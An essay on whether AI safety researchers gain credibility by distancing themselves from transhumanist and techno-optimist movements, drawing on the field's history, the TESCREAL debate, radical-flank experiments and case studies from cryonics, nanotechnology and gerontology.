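# Should AI safety researchers distance themselves from techno-optimist movements to gain credibility?

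## Which movements are meant, and how is AI safety connected to them?

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Part of the field deals with catastrophe, in particular the possibility that AI systems far more capable than people will escape human control and, in the worst case, kill everyone. Many of the first people to work on that problem came from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their current biological limits, or from related groups that looked forward to superhuman machines. Critics still cite that origin as a reason to distrust the field.

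Some safety researchers and organisations have responded by distancing themselves, which here means taking any public step that weakens a visible link to a movement. Whether such steps have led AI researchers, policymakers or the wider public to take safety ideas more seriously is largely an empirical question. It is hard to examine without knowing which movement each piece of evidence concerns, and people on all sides use the movements' names loosely.

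### The movements

| Movement | Central view | Speed or caution on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to go beyond present human biological limits, for instance on lifespan and intelligence. | Divided |
| Extropianism | An early and very optimistic branch of transhumanism, which the philosopher Max More started in California in the late 1980s. | Mostly speed |
| Singularitarianism | Machine superintelligence will transform the world, and people should work to bring it about or steer it. | Speed at first, later split |
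| Techno-optimism | Faster technological progress is the main source of human welfare, and governments should seldom restrain it. | Speed |
| Effective accelerationism (e/acc) | A movement that began online in 2022. Its members want companies to build AI as fast as possible and oppose safety regulation. | Speed |
| Rationalism | A community around the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong, whose members try to reason and decide better. It has little to do with the older philosophical doctrine of the same name. | Mostly caution |
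| Effective altruism (EA) | A movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good, and a large source of funds and staff for AI safety. | Mostly caution |

Transhumanism is the hardest of these movements to place. Ben Goertzel, who has led the largest transhumanist association, thinks the risk of extinction from AI is low. The philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded that association and in 2002 published one of the founding papers on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanently ruined future. Knowing that someone is a transhumanist therefore gives you little idea whether they want AI development to slow down, whereas a member of e/acc almost certainly doesn't.

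The word "singularity" also causes confusion because it covers two different ideas. One is accelerating change, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's thesis that technologies improve exponentially on predictable curves. The other is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems until they far exceed human ability. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, credits the first clear statement of the second idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Most of the early safety arguments rest on the idea of an intelligence explosion, which suggests that people may get no second try, whereas Kurzweil's predictable curves suggest a future they can plan for.

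The meaning of the movement's name shifted in the same way. According to LessWrong's reference entry *Singularitarianism*, Mark Plus coined the term, Yudkowsky then narrowed it to activists who would create a singularity for the benefit of all humanity, and Kurzweil later used it without Yudkowsky's principles. A machine learning researcher who heard the word around 2010 could easily have thought of Kurzweil's curves when the speaker meant Good's intelligence explosion.

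### A common origin on mailing lists

Fear of intelligent machines is older than any of these groups. Luke Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas about AI risk begins with Samuel Butler, who worried in 1863 that machines would replace humans as the dominant agents on the planet. In 1951, Alan Turing described how machine intelligence could quickly lead to machine takeover. By 1970, I. J. Good had proposed an association to study machine superintelligence and had pointed out that switching off the power might not stop a machine that could outwit its operators.

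Transhumanist circles added a place to work on such ideas at length. More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and set up the Extropy Institute in 1992. Its email list, the Extropians list, opened in 1991 and hosted hundreds of discussions. Muehlhauser writes that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel later developed the ideas from these discussions in public. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* mentions Bostrom and Yudkowsky among its notable members, along with Kurzweil, the economist Robin Hanson and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI as an academic subject. The list was a fringe forum, but some of its members had standing elsewhere.

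Two offshoots matter for what came later. The first was the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom founded with the philosopher David Pearce in 1998. In *Announcement*, Bostrom (1998) gave its aim as "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline" and promised to raise awareness of the risks of new technologies as well as the benefits. Seven years later, Bostrom wrote that the founders had wanted a more "academically respectable" transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that some critics saw in earlier gatherings. This was a very early case of distancing for the sake of credibility, and it took place inside transhumanism, with the founders backing away from the manner of the earlier groups but keeping their beliefs.

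The second offshoot was Yudkowsky's smaller list for Singularitarians, people interested in bringing about the singularity "as fast as possible". In April 1999, when he was 19, he invited readers of the Extropians list to join it (*LIST*, Yudkowsky 1999). He wanted practical talk about companies, money and projects. He barred debate on whether a given future is desirable in principle, along with nearly all discussion of ethics, and referred anyone who wanted either back to the Extropians list. The document shows almost no caution. The group's discussion of superintelligence later moved to SL4, another descendant of the Extropians list.

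In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, to speed up the creation of AI. The institute's own papers suggest that it turned towards risk gradually, though histories often date the change to 2005, when it moved to Silicon Valley. In May 2004 Emerson, its new executive director, announced a plan to build the world's first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks, in *The SIAI Voice*, a bulletin sent to the SL4 mailing list (Emerson, 2004). The same passage set out a policy of not starting any project with major existential risk until someone had proved that the net result would be good for all of humanity. Elsewhere in the bulletin, Emerson advised readers to hasten AI if they wanted to hasten the singularity, and to work on "Friendly AI", the institute's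 term for AI with reliably benevolent goals, if they wanted to protect it.

That bulletin is also good evidence that the groups were close. The institute sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's 2004 conference in Toronto, where speakers included Bostrom, who chaired the association, and the president of the Extropy Institute. The institute was tiny. The largest gift it recorded for March and April 2004 was $7,000, and it was looking for donors to match $10,000 towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky.

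From 2006 the institute ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Yudkowsky started at Stanford with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The local press presented the first summit as transhumanism's debut in the San Francisco Bay Area. At the end of 2012 the institute sold the summit and its own name, and it has since been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

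Effective altruism became connected to AI safety by a different route. Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and its staff later shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the EA movement, later recommended grants to MIRI of about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. MIRI's founders belonged to a transhumanist circle, and its support from effective altruism came later.

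### The TESCREAL thesis

The most influential argument that this history discredits the field comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and former Google researcher, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements they treat as one overlapping bundle: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their 2024 paper, which Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they contend that the thinking behind much of the effort to build AGI is "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century".

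Jaiswal (2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The argument starts with a history of eugenics. A first wave of eugenicists, from Francis Galton onwards, tried to improve the "human stock" by influencing who had children. A second wave arrived in the 1990s, once genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres regard the TESCREAL movements as the clearest example of this second wave. Transhumanism links the two waves. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, as Globaia notes in its outline of Gebru and Torres's paper.

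Gebru and Torres argue that the movements share habits of mind as well as ancestry. In their account, the movements swing between utopia and apocalypse, as religions do, predicting that AGI will either solve every problem or end the world. They also argue that the prejudices of the old eugenicists persist in these communities, citing the preoccupation with IQ, statements by leading figures, and support for Charles Murray, whose work on race and intelligence they regard as scientific racism. Finally, they say that wealthy backers, including Thiel, Elon Musk and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle.

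They conclude that a system meant to do any task is unsafe from the start, because it has no defined use and so nobody can design tests to establish what it should and should not do. They want developers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. They also argue that talk of extinction helps companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while avoiding responsibility for harms they are causing now. A safety researcher could accept the point about testing without accepting any of the genealogy.

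Critics have continued to use the thesis. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports that some researchers in AI ethics think these ideologies undermine the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In an October 2025 article in the online magazine Truthdig, Torres accused Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, of hiding a transhumanist agenda behind concern about AI safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, relies on Gebru and Torres for its claim that the safety community has deep ties to eugenics. Critics still link AI safety to these ideologies more than a decade after MIRI gave up the word "singularity".

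### Brennan's reply

The writer Ozy Brennan criticizes the thesis in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* but concedes that even the two people who seem least alike share important assumptions. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he expects AGI to wipe out humanity. Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who wrote a well-known techno-optimist manifesto, believes that delay causes deaths AI could have prevented. Both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will get very strange very soon, and that humanity's descendants can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about a great deal but, as a medieval peasant would notice, share a framework of elections, free criticism and equal laws.

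Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it, and writes as if anyone who holds one of the seven views holds them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism. Brennan adds that the real dispute between Torres and the longtermists is a factual one, over how likely AI is to kill everyone in the coming decades, and that settling who holds which philosophy does not help answer it. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one, and on that policy is far closer to Yudkowsky than either of them is to Andreessen.

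Gebru and Torres are right about where the institutions came from. A 2004 newsletter shows the Singularity Institute, the World Transhumanist Association and the Extropy Institute sharing a conference programme. They are also right that transhumanists have tended to play down the uncomfortable parts of their own history. Bostrom describes the eugenics programmes frankly, including the forced sterilisation of some 64,000 people in the United States, but he introduces Huxley as the first head of UNESCO and a founder of the World Wildlife Fund without mentioning his involvement in the Eugenics Society. Brennan's essay deals mostly with Torres's views on ethics and doesn't address the eugenics charge or the argument about systems that nobody can test.

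The thesis is weakest where it infers present beliefs from ancestry. Huxley was both a eugenicist and a transhumanist, but that is not evidence about a researcher who thinks an AI system might resist being switched off, a worry Good raised independently of the Extropians. Quotations from prominent figures also cannot establish how common an attitude is among thousands of people. According to Jaiswal's summary, Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people who work on AGI do not hold these worldviews, and that their claim is about what drives the AGI race. Critics who apply the acronym to individual safety researchers often omit that qualification.

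Brennan is right that people inside the bundle want opposite policies, and this is what matters most to a legislator. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a critical study of how AI executives talk, makes the same observation about longtermism, which can motivate warnings about existential risk or make the pursuit of AGI look like a duty to future generations. Torres considers the difference less important. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), Torres reports that Andreessen's Twitter profile for a time included the word "TESCREAList", and presents AI's boosters and its doomers as two camps with a common origin. Elsewhere Torres has called the futures that e/acc and effective altruism hope for "more or less identical". That may be a fair description of their hopes for the distant future, but it is a poor guide to how either group would vote on an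 AI bill.

Whether distancing would help depends on which reading is right. If Gebru and Torres are right, a new name or a cancelled membership changes nothing, because they object to the goal of building AGI and the picture of the future behind it. If Brennan is right, many safety researchers are being blamed for beliefs they never held, and saying so plainly might help.

### Kinds of distance, and three audiences

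Distancing can mean at least five things. An organisation can change its name. A researcher can change the wording of an argument, for example from "singularity" to "loss of control". People can give up membership, including speaking slots, board seats and sponsorships. They can refuse or replace a source of funding. And they can reject the movement's beliefs, either by changing their minds or by saying that they never agreed.

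A person or organisation can distance itself from a movement in one way but not in others. The Singularity Institute could have changed its name and kept sponsoring transhumanist conferences. Max More replaced "spontaneous order", a libertarian phrase, with "open society" in his list of extropian principles, but it is difficult for outsiders to tell how far his politics had also changed. The easiest steps to take are also the easiest to recognise as superficial. An organisation that changes its name bears a small expense and loses some recognition, whereas one that turns down its main funder may lose half its staff, and nobody can honestly change their beliefs as a tactic.

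Nanotechnology, a neighbouring field, offers an example of researchers distancing themselves from a movement's beliefs. Eric Drexler popularised nanotechnology in the 1980s as a way to build almost anything atom by atom, and many transhumanists took up the idea. Bostrom recounts that mainstream nanotechnologists then sought to distance themselves from Drexler's claims, and that the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's proposed molecular assemblers were impossible. By 2005 worldwide research funding had reached billions of dollars, and little of it went to anything like Drexler's plan. The field did well after the break, but it also had chemistry and materials to offer, so we can't tell from this case how much the break contributed.

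Credibility also depends on the audience. Machine learning researchers can read the technical work, and presumably care whether it looks like their own. Policymakers and their staff mostly cannot, so they have more reason to ask who is paying for the advice and who else is involved. The public learns about the subject through the news, and journalists have trouble keeping the factions apart. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide published by NPR in September 2026, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two opposing sides. A step that helps with one audience may go unnoticed by another. It could even do harm if a computer scientist sees a dropped label as rigour and a reporter sees it as concealment.

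### Why effective altruism is only a proxy

Much of the recent evidence about association concerns effective altruism (EA), which is not a techno-optimist movement. On AI, its members mostly argue for caution, and e/acc arose largely as a reaction against people like them. A safety researcher who breaks with EA is therefore moving away from other cautious people and might look friendlier to fast progress. Breaking with e/acc or with 1999-style singularitarians would instead distance the researcher from people who want fast progress.

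Critics also object to the movements for different reasons. Links to transhumanism can lead critics to dismiss AI risk as science fiction or a new form of eugenics. EA attracts suspicion about money and influence, and is associated with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist who, in Brennan's words, went on to "commit an enormous fraud". If policymakers viewed EA less favourably after his company collapsed in 2022, that is weak evidence of how they would view a scientist who once gave a talk at a Singularity Summit.

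Breaking with EA also carries more financial risk than breaking with transhumanism. EA funds a good deal of AI safety research, so an organisation that cuts ties may lose the money it needs to do the work that was supposed to gain it credibility. The World Transhumanist Association had around 3,000 members in 2005 and ran entirely on volunteers, so leaving it put nobody's salary at risk.

Evidence about EA can still show that a mechanism exists. If officials discount an argument once they learn who funded it, they might well discount one from a known transhumanist too. Finding out whether all three audiences would discount the transhumanist's argument, and by how much, requires separate evidence. The TESCREAL label makes that evidence harder to get because it covers seven movements, and a listener put off by the label could be reacting to any of them.

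## How can an association raise or lower a researcher's credibility?

Nobody has time to check every claim, so people decide what to read partly by where it comes from. Readers usually notice the author's employer, journal, funder and associates before they weigh any argument, so they can dismiss a paper without having found a mistake in it.

### The source as a cue

Suppose reading a paper takes a busy AI researcher 1 unit of effort, and a sound paper gives her 20 units of benefit. She thinks 20% of papers from ordinary laboratories are sound, but only 2% of papers from futurist groups. The expected benefit of reading a paper is then 0.20 × 20 = 4 units if it comes from an ordinary laboratory and 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 units if it comes from a futurist group. Only the first is greater than the effort of reading, so she reads all the papers from ordinary laboratories and none from futurist groups.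 Her policy is sensible given her estimates. But if they are right, she misses one sound paper in every fifty she ignores, and because she never reads those papers, she can't find out whether 2% was too low.

Whether a new label would help the futurists depends on why she gave their paper 2%. Suppose she distrusts futurists but has no particular view of their claim (say, that a very capable machine might resist being switched off). She would then give the same paper from a university her usual 20%, and she would read it. If she thinks the claim is silly whoever makes it, her estimate stays at 2% even with a university's name on the paper.

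Most readers probably fall somewhere in between. If the claim alone would lower her estimate to 8%, and the futurist label lowers it further to 2%, then dropping the label raises the expected value to 1.6 and she starts reading. If the claim alone would lower her estimate to 4%, dropping the label doubles it from 2%, but the expected value is only 0.8, which is still too low for her to start reading. A survey would then show that her opinion of the field had improved, even though her reading habits hadn't changed.

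A futurist might object that the stakes are high enough to justify reading a paper about human extinction even if it is unlikely to be sound. If a sound paper on the subject is worth 200 units rather than 20, a 2% chance that the paper is sound makes it worth 4, and the reader ought to read it. But many people predict the end of the world, and a reader who accepted this argument would have to read all of them, so she has some reason to resist it.

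Labels also lose their value when everyone adopts them. Suppose there are 100 ordinary papers, of which 20 are sound, and 100 futurist papers, of which 2 are. If the futurists all start to look like ordinary laboratories, the reader faces 200 similar papers, of which 22, or 11%, are sound. At an expected value of 2.2 she reads them all, and the futurists gain at the ordinary laboratories' expense. With 900 futurist papers, the sound share would fall to 3.8% and she would stop reading any of them. Ordinary laboratories therefore have a reason to keep the two groups distinguishable, even if they have nothing against the futurists.

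### How scientists draw the line

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn, in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), coined the term "boundary work" for scientists' efforts to mark some people and claims as belonging to science and others as outside it. Philosophers have never agreed on a test for making this distinction, because, as *Everyone knows what science is…until you ask* explains, every criterion they have proposed has exceptions. Yet schools teach chemistry and not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds physicists but not psychics, so people must be drawing a line in practice.

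Gieryn found that scientists draw the boundary of science in different places depending on what they need. John Tyndall, who promoted science in public lectures in Victorian Britain, stressed facts and usefulness when his rivals were clergymen, and theory and pure knowledge when they were engineers. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences separated basic research from technology when it wanted to keep the government from restricting publication, then blurred the difference when it wanted to remind legislators of research's practical benefits. Gieryn doesn't accuse any of them of bad faith, since science is both practical and pure.

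Scientists also use boundary work to exclude rivals who call themselves scientists. Gieryn's example is phrenology, the doctrine that each mental faculty has its own organ in the brain, whose size an expert can judge from bumps on the skull. George Combe, who championed it in Edinburgh, was accepted as a legitimate scientist until about 1820. His opponents, many of them anatomists, complained that he had a quasi-religious mission, that he appealed to the public instead of to experts, and that his theories were too vague to refute. William Hamilton, a philosopher, tested Combe's claim that men have a larger cerebellum than women and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one.

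The anatomists won the dispute. Combe failed to get the chair of logic at Edinburgh, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science wouldn't let him form a phrenological section. Physiological psychologists nevertheless took over some of the ideas of Franz Joseph Gall, phrenology's founder, without accepting Combe as a colleague. An idea can gain standing while the people who promoted it lose theirs, which matters when asking whom distancing is supposed to help. Most of the complaints against Combe also concerned his claims and methods, so renaming phrenology would not have answered them.

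AI researchers have done boundary work too. In 2009, a panel of their main American association expressed scepticism about an intelligence explosion. It is harder to establish whether boundary work benefits the researchers who do it. Gieryn thinks Tyndall's campaign "seems to have improved the fortunes of science", and public spending on civil research in Britain had reached £2 million by 1914. But much else changed in the two decades after Tyndall's death in 1893, so the spending may have had other causes.

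### When extreme neighbours help

Disreputable associates can hurt a group's reputation, as boundary work assumes, but research on protest movements suggests that they can also help it. A movement's radicals can increase or decrease support for its moderates, which is called the radical flank effect. Psychologists call it assimilation when people attribute the radicals' faults to the moderates, and contrast when the moderates seem more reasonable by comparison.

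Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), tested this in two online experiments in the United States, one on animal rights with 1,116 participants and one on climate change with 1,656. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. They varied the first group's aims and tactics separately, making four versions, and gave everyone the same description of the second, moderate group. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

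When the first group used radical tactics, participants thought better of the moderates:

| Attitude to the moderate group | Other group's tactics moderate | Other group's tactics radical | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 | 0.14 |
| Animal rights: identification (7-point scale) | 4.09 | 4.44 | 0.19 |
| Climate: support (100-point scale) | 69.31 | 73.15 | 0.14 |
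| Climate: identification (100-point scale) | 53.78 | 59.02 | 0.17 |
| Climate: willingness to act (100-point scale) | 48.88 | 53.13 | 0.13 |

These effects are small. A difference of 0.14 standard deviations means that if you picked one person at random from each condition, the one who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly about 54 times in 100. The effect didn't depend on whether people were Republicans, Democrats or independents, and the radical tactics didn't measurably reduce support for the wider cause.

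The result for aims bears more closely on AI safety, because transhumanists have unusual beliefs and hopes but pursue them mostly by writing papers and holding conferences. Radical aims badly hurt support for the group that held them, cutting it from 4.46 to 2.53 in the animal rights experiment, but they made no significant difference to support for the moderates in either experiment. On this evidence, the public wouldn't think much better or worse of a cautious safety group because some people associated with it hope to live for ever.

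There are good reasons to be cautious about that result. The participants were members of the public, and machine learning researchers may judge their colleagues differently. They read about the two groups one straight after the other, which Simpson and colleagues say favours contrast. Most importantly, the two groups were separate organisations. Simpson and colleagues expect that the benefit would shrink, and might reverse, if opponents persuaded the public that radicals and moderates were one body. The TESCREAL label is an attempt to do something similar, and the two camps did overlap in the early days of AI safety, when Bostrom and Yudkowsky belonged to both.

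Later work also finds that the effect varies. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States invented newspaper articles about protests, some with a radical wing and some without. In the British experiment, which was about a university's catering, the radicals raised support for the moderates. In the American experiment, which was about fracking, the radicals lowered support for themselves. People who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics.

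When moderates benefit from radicals' actions, the radicals usually lose support. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, in six experiments by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, extreme protest made people identify less with the movement. But Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes an experiment in which extreme protests increased people's concern about climate change and their intention to act on it, even though the extreme protesters lost support.

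Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on AI campaigners, although AI now has both kinds. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes what happened after the protest group Stop AI named a person as having threatened AI companies. PauseAI US, which wants a temporary halt to the training of the most powerful systems, said it "does not work with StopAI" and stressed its commitment to non-violence and the law. PauseAI had organised a protest with the same person the year before. PauseAI US was distancing itself over tactics, which the experiments support more than distancing over beliefs.

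### Cryonics: a ban on people, not only on ideas

Evidence from the history of whole fields is messier than evidence from experiments, but it covers decades and real careers. Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), examines how new fields succeed or fail, using cases chosen partly because they resembled research on AI risk. Cryonics and Drexler's version of nanotechnology stood out for their slow growth. Muehlhauser noticed that advocates in both fields courted the general public before they had done much technical work, and disparaged scientists in neighboring fields, who responded by excluding them. He stresses that these are rough impressions, and that both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful.

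Cryonicists freeze people after death in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Cryobiologists study life at low temperatures and work on storing things such as blood cells, embryos and, eventually, whole organs. The most detailed history of their quarrel is *Cold War* (1991) by Mike Darwin, a cryonicist who describes himself as one of the "generals" in the fight and warns readers to allow for his prejudices. Muehlhauser relied on this history.

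Cryobiologists and cryonicists began on fairly good terms. In 1968 the cryobiologist Arthur Rowe gave practical advice by telephone on how to freeze a patient, and his colleague Armand Karow took cryonicists' money for his research and wrote a column for their newsletter. By early 1970, according to Darwin, other members of the Society for Cryobiology had pressed every cryobiologist on the cryonicists' advisory board to resign. Karow came to believe that he had lost a place on the editorial board of the society's journal because of his association with cryonicists, and told Darwin he had "learned his lesson".

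In September 1982, members of the Society for Cryobiology voted by a large majority for a rule that allowed its governors to refuse or expel cryonicists. The rule is still in the society's *Bylaws* (1995), which list the freezing of "deceased persons in anticipation of their reanimation" among the practices for which someone could lose membership.

A 1985 decision came close to a natural test of how much the label mattered. Cryonicists submitted two abstracts on cooling dogs and replacing their blood, work that had nothing to do with freezing the dead. The society's president and treasurer defended the work and asked the researchers to let it appear without naming their institution or funders. The researchers agreed, but the board still voted against publication, ten to none with one abstention, on the grounds that it would be "detrimental to the Society". James Southard, a later vice-president,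 said on television that the research had failed peer review as science, but the only reason given in the minutes that Darwin quotes is the damage to the society.

The reader in the invented example ignores a paper because she expects it to be bad, but the board knew what was in these abstracts and still refused them because of what other people might conclude about the society. Removing the names didn't address that concern, since everyone who mattered already knew whose work it was.

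Some months later, the cryobiologist Peter Mazur wrote a letter to the society's lawyer in which he sorted "body-freezers" by how public they were. He wrote that known cryonicists who submitted adequate science gave the society "the most problem", while people who privately shared their aims but otherwise behaved as ordinary cryobiologists caused little concern. Mazur worried about press coverage and younger members leaving, and he also mentioned that the society's liability insurance was about to cost five times as much.

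It is hard to say what cryobiology gained. The society avoided being associated with cryonics, which may have been all it wanted. Darwin claims that the field lost money and talented recruits because of the feud, though he has an obvious interest in thinking so. Mainstream scientists have since made progress toward the goal that the two groups shared. One promising route was vitrification, which means cooling tissue into a glassy state without forming ice. Greg Fahy, the treasurer who had defended the dog research, did much to develop it. In October 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported storing vitrified pig kidneys at −150 °C, one of them for more than a year, and rewarming them. Phelan reports in *Scientists Just Revived Pig Kidneys Frozen for a Year* (2026) that the kidneys' vital functions suffered little damage. According to Gardner in *Landmark Study Demonstrates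 First Successful Long-Term Cryopreservation and Nanowarming of Human-Scale Kidneys* (2026), a research centre that receives National Science Foundation money supported the work.

Cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead, is still outside accepted science. The Society for Cryobiology removed its ban in December 2017, but a statement the next year called the practice "an act of speculation or hope, not science". Cryonicists have tried to gain credibility through better-placed people. Biostasis' *Scientists' Open Letter on Cryonics* calls the practice "a legitimate science-based endeavor" and advertises signatories from MIT, Harvard, NASA and Cambridge.

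If AI safety resembles this story, the Singularity Institute corresponds to the cryonicists, not to a learned society defending an existing reputation. A machine learning researcher who took the institute's money in 2005 would have been closer to Karow. Karow's experience suggests that such a researcher might protect their career by leaving early and quietly, but that the association could still harm their reputation.

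### Nanotechnology: the name stayed and the idea left

In nanotechnology, too, established scientists excluded Drexler, but they kept the word he had made famous. Muehlhauser writes that when the US government set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative, it largely left Drexler out and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. Most of what people now call nanotechnology is work of that kind. The initiative began in 2000, though Muehlhauser dates it to 2003, when Congress wrote it into law.

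The chemists and materials scientists gained research money, which their own work might have won them anyway, and a name that the public already found exciting. Drexler's molecular assemblers had still attracted no significant funding or scientific attention by 2017.

Changing their label could hardly have saved them, because Smalley's objection, that assemblers were impossible, would have applied to the same proposal from any laboratory. Their credibility suffered mostly because of the claim itself, but Drexler's personal reputation made things worse. Some scientists had long regarded him as "part of the lunatic fringe", a phrase Muehlhauser quotes from the writer Ed Regis.

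Research on building structures from DNA took a different course. Ned Seeman worked on it for about twenty years, with few others in the field, and produced experimental results that were impressive though not yet useful. In the early 2000s the tools became good enough for other groups to join in. Seeman also aimed to arrange matter at a very small scale, but he had results that a sceptical chemist could inspect.

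The social resemblance to AI safety is strong, since in both cases a small group with a popular following irritated the scientists it needed to convince. But nobody has since built a molecular assembler, whereas AI systems have become far more capable. That progress would have made researchers take AI risk more seriously whatever its advocates called themselves, so it is hard to credit a change of name.

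### Life extension: partial overlap

Gerontologists, who study ageing, had a milder version of the same quarrel. In the early 2000s Aubrey de Grey, a computer scientist by training and a popular figure among transhumanists, proposed treating ageing as an engineering problem. His plan listed seven kinds of damage that build up in the body and suggested a way to repair or work around each. He also told journalists that the first person to live to 1,000 might already be alive.

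In 2005, 28 researchers on ageing published a joint attack on de Grey's plan, saying it commanded no respect among informed scientists. Their field, gerontology, had spent decades separating itself from sellers of youth potions. The political scientist Robert Binstock had argued in 2003 that its leaders attacked "anti-ageing medicine" partly to preserve their hard-won legitimacy and research funds. A few months before the 2005 attack, MIT's magazine *Technology Review* had offered a prize to any molecular biologist who could show that the plan was too wrong to deserve learned debate. In 2006 its judges decided that no entrant had done so, though they did not endorse the plan either.

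Mainstream gerontologists kept their public funding, but no one can know how much of it they would have lost by staying silent. One item on de Grey's list, the removal of senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but do not die, became a busy area of ordinary research after a team at the Mayo Clinic reported in 2011 that clearing such cells delayed several disorders of ageing in mice. De Grey neither discovered those cells nor did the experiment, so crediting him as the field's source for the idea would be too generous. The talk of thousand-year lives did not become part of mainstream research.

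Of the three fields, this one is intellectually the closest to AI safety. Researchers could test parts of the plan separately without accepting de Grey's picture of the future, much as a computer scientist can study whether a system resists being switched off without taking a view on the singularity. The social positions still differ, because the scientists who signed the attack in 2005 already had laboratories and grants, while AI safety researchers would be distancing themselves to gain credibility.

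### Outsiders who gained standing

Cryobiologists, chemists and gerontologists already had professional standing when they pushed visionaries away. Early AI safety researchers lacked that standing, and would have left one marginal group with no assurance that another group would accept them. Some of Muehlhauser's other cases are more useful because they concern outsiders who succeeded.

The conservative legal movement in the United States deliberately distanced itself from business. Muehlhauser draws on a history by the political scientist Steven Teles, which describes how the movement's early law firms depended on local businessmen who dropped their conservative principles whenever state intervention suited them. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for a conservative foundation, arguing that the movement should depend less on business, improve its moral reputation, compete over ideas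 in universities, and base itself near Washington. Foundations moved their money accordingly, and large successes followed. Since the movement made all these changes at once, the break with business can explain only part of its success.

The law and economics movement did well by teaching the people it wanted to persuade. Henry Manne, a law professor, ran courses that trained judges and legal academics in economics, and by 1990 about 40% of US federal judges had attended one. Cryonicists, by contrast, spent much of the 1980s arguing with cryobiologists on television.

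Muehlhauser's most thorough case study is of bioethics, a field whose rise had little to do with reputation. Until the 1960s, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics, but most didn't want to spend time on it. Theologians and philosophers took up the subject with perhaps $10 million to $20 million from philanthropists and other funders. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did. Commissions and courts turned to bioethicists when they needed experts, which many doctors resented.

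AI safety began in a similar gap, with outsiders working full time on a question that most AI researchers weren't studying, but such a gap can close. In Europe, medical societies kept their authority over ethics, and the historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, says that aspiring bioethicists there remained "second-tier authorities".

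## Did dropping the singularity label win over AI researchers?

AI researchers, as well as outsiders, had given some thought to superhuman machines. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), their main American society, asked a panel of leading researchers to consider the field's long-term effects on society. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, which they chose partly because molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering there in 1975.

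In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, their interim report as the panel's co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009) describe two popular expectations as "radical": Kurzweil's utopia, with its "technological singularity", and the fear of losing control of intelligent machines, which they trace to novels and films. The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. One group of panellists, which looked at what worried the public, suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely.

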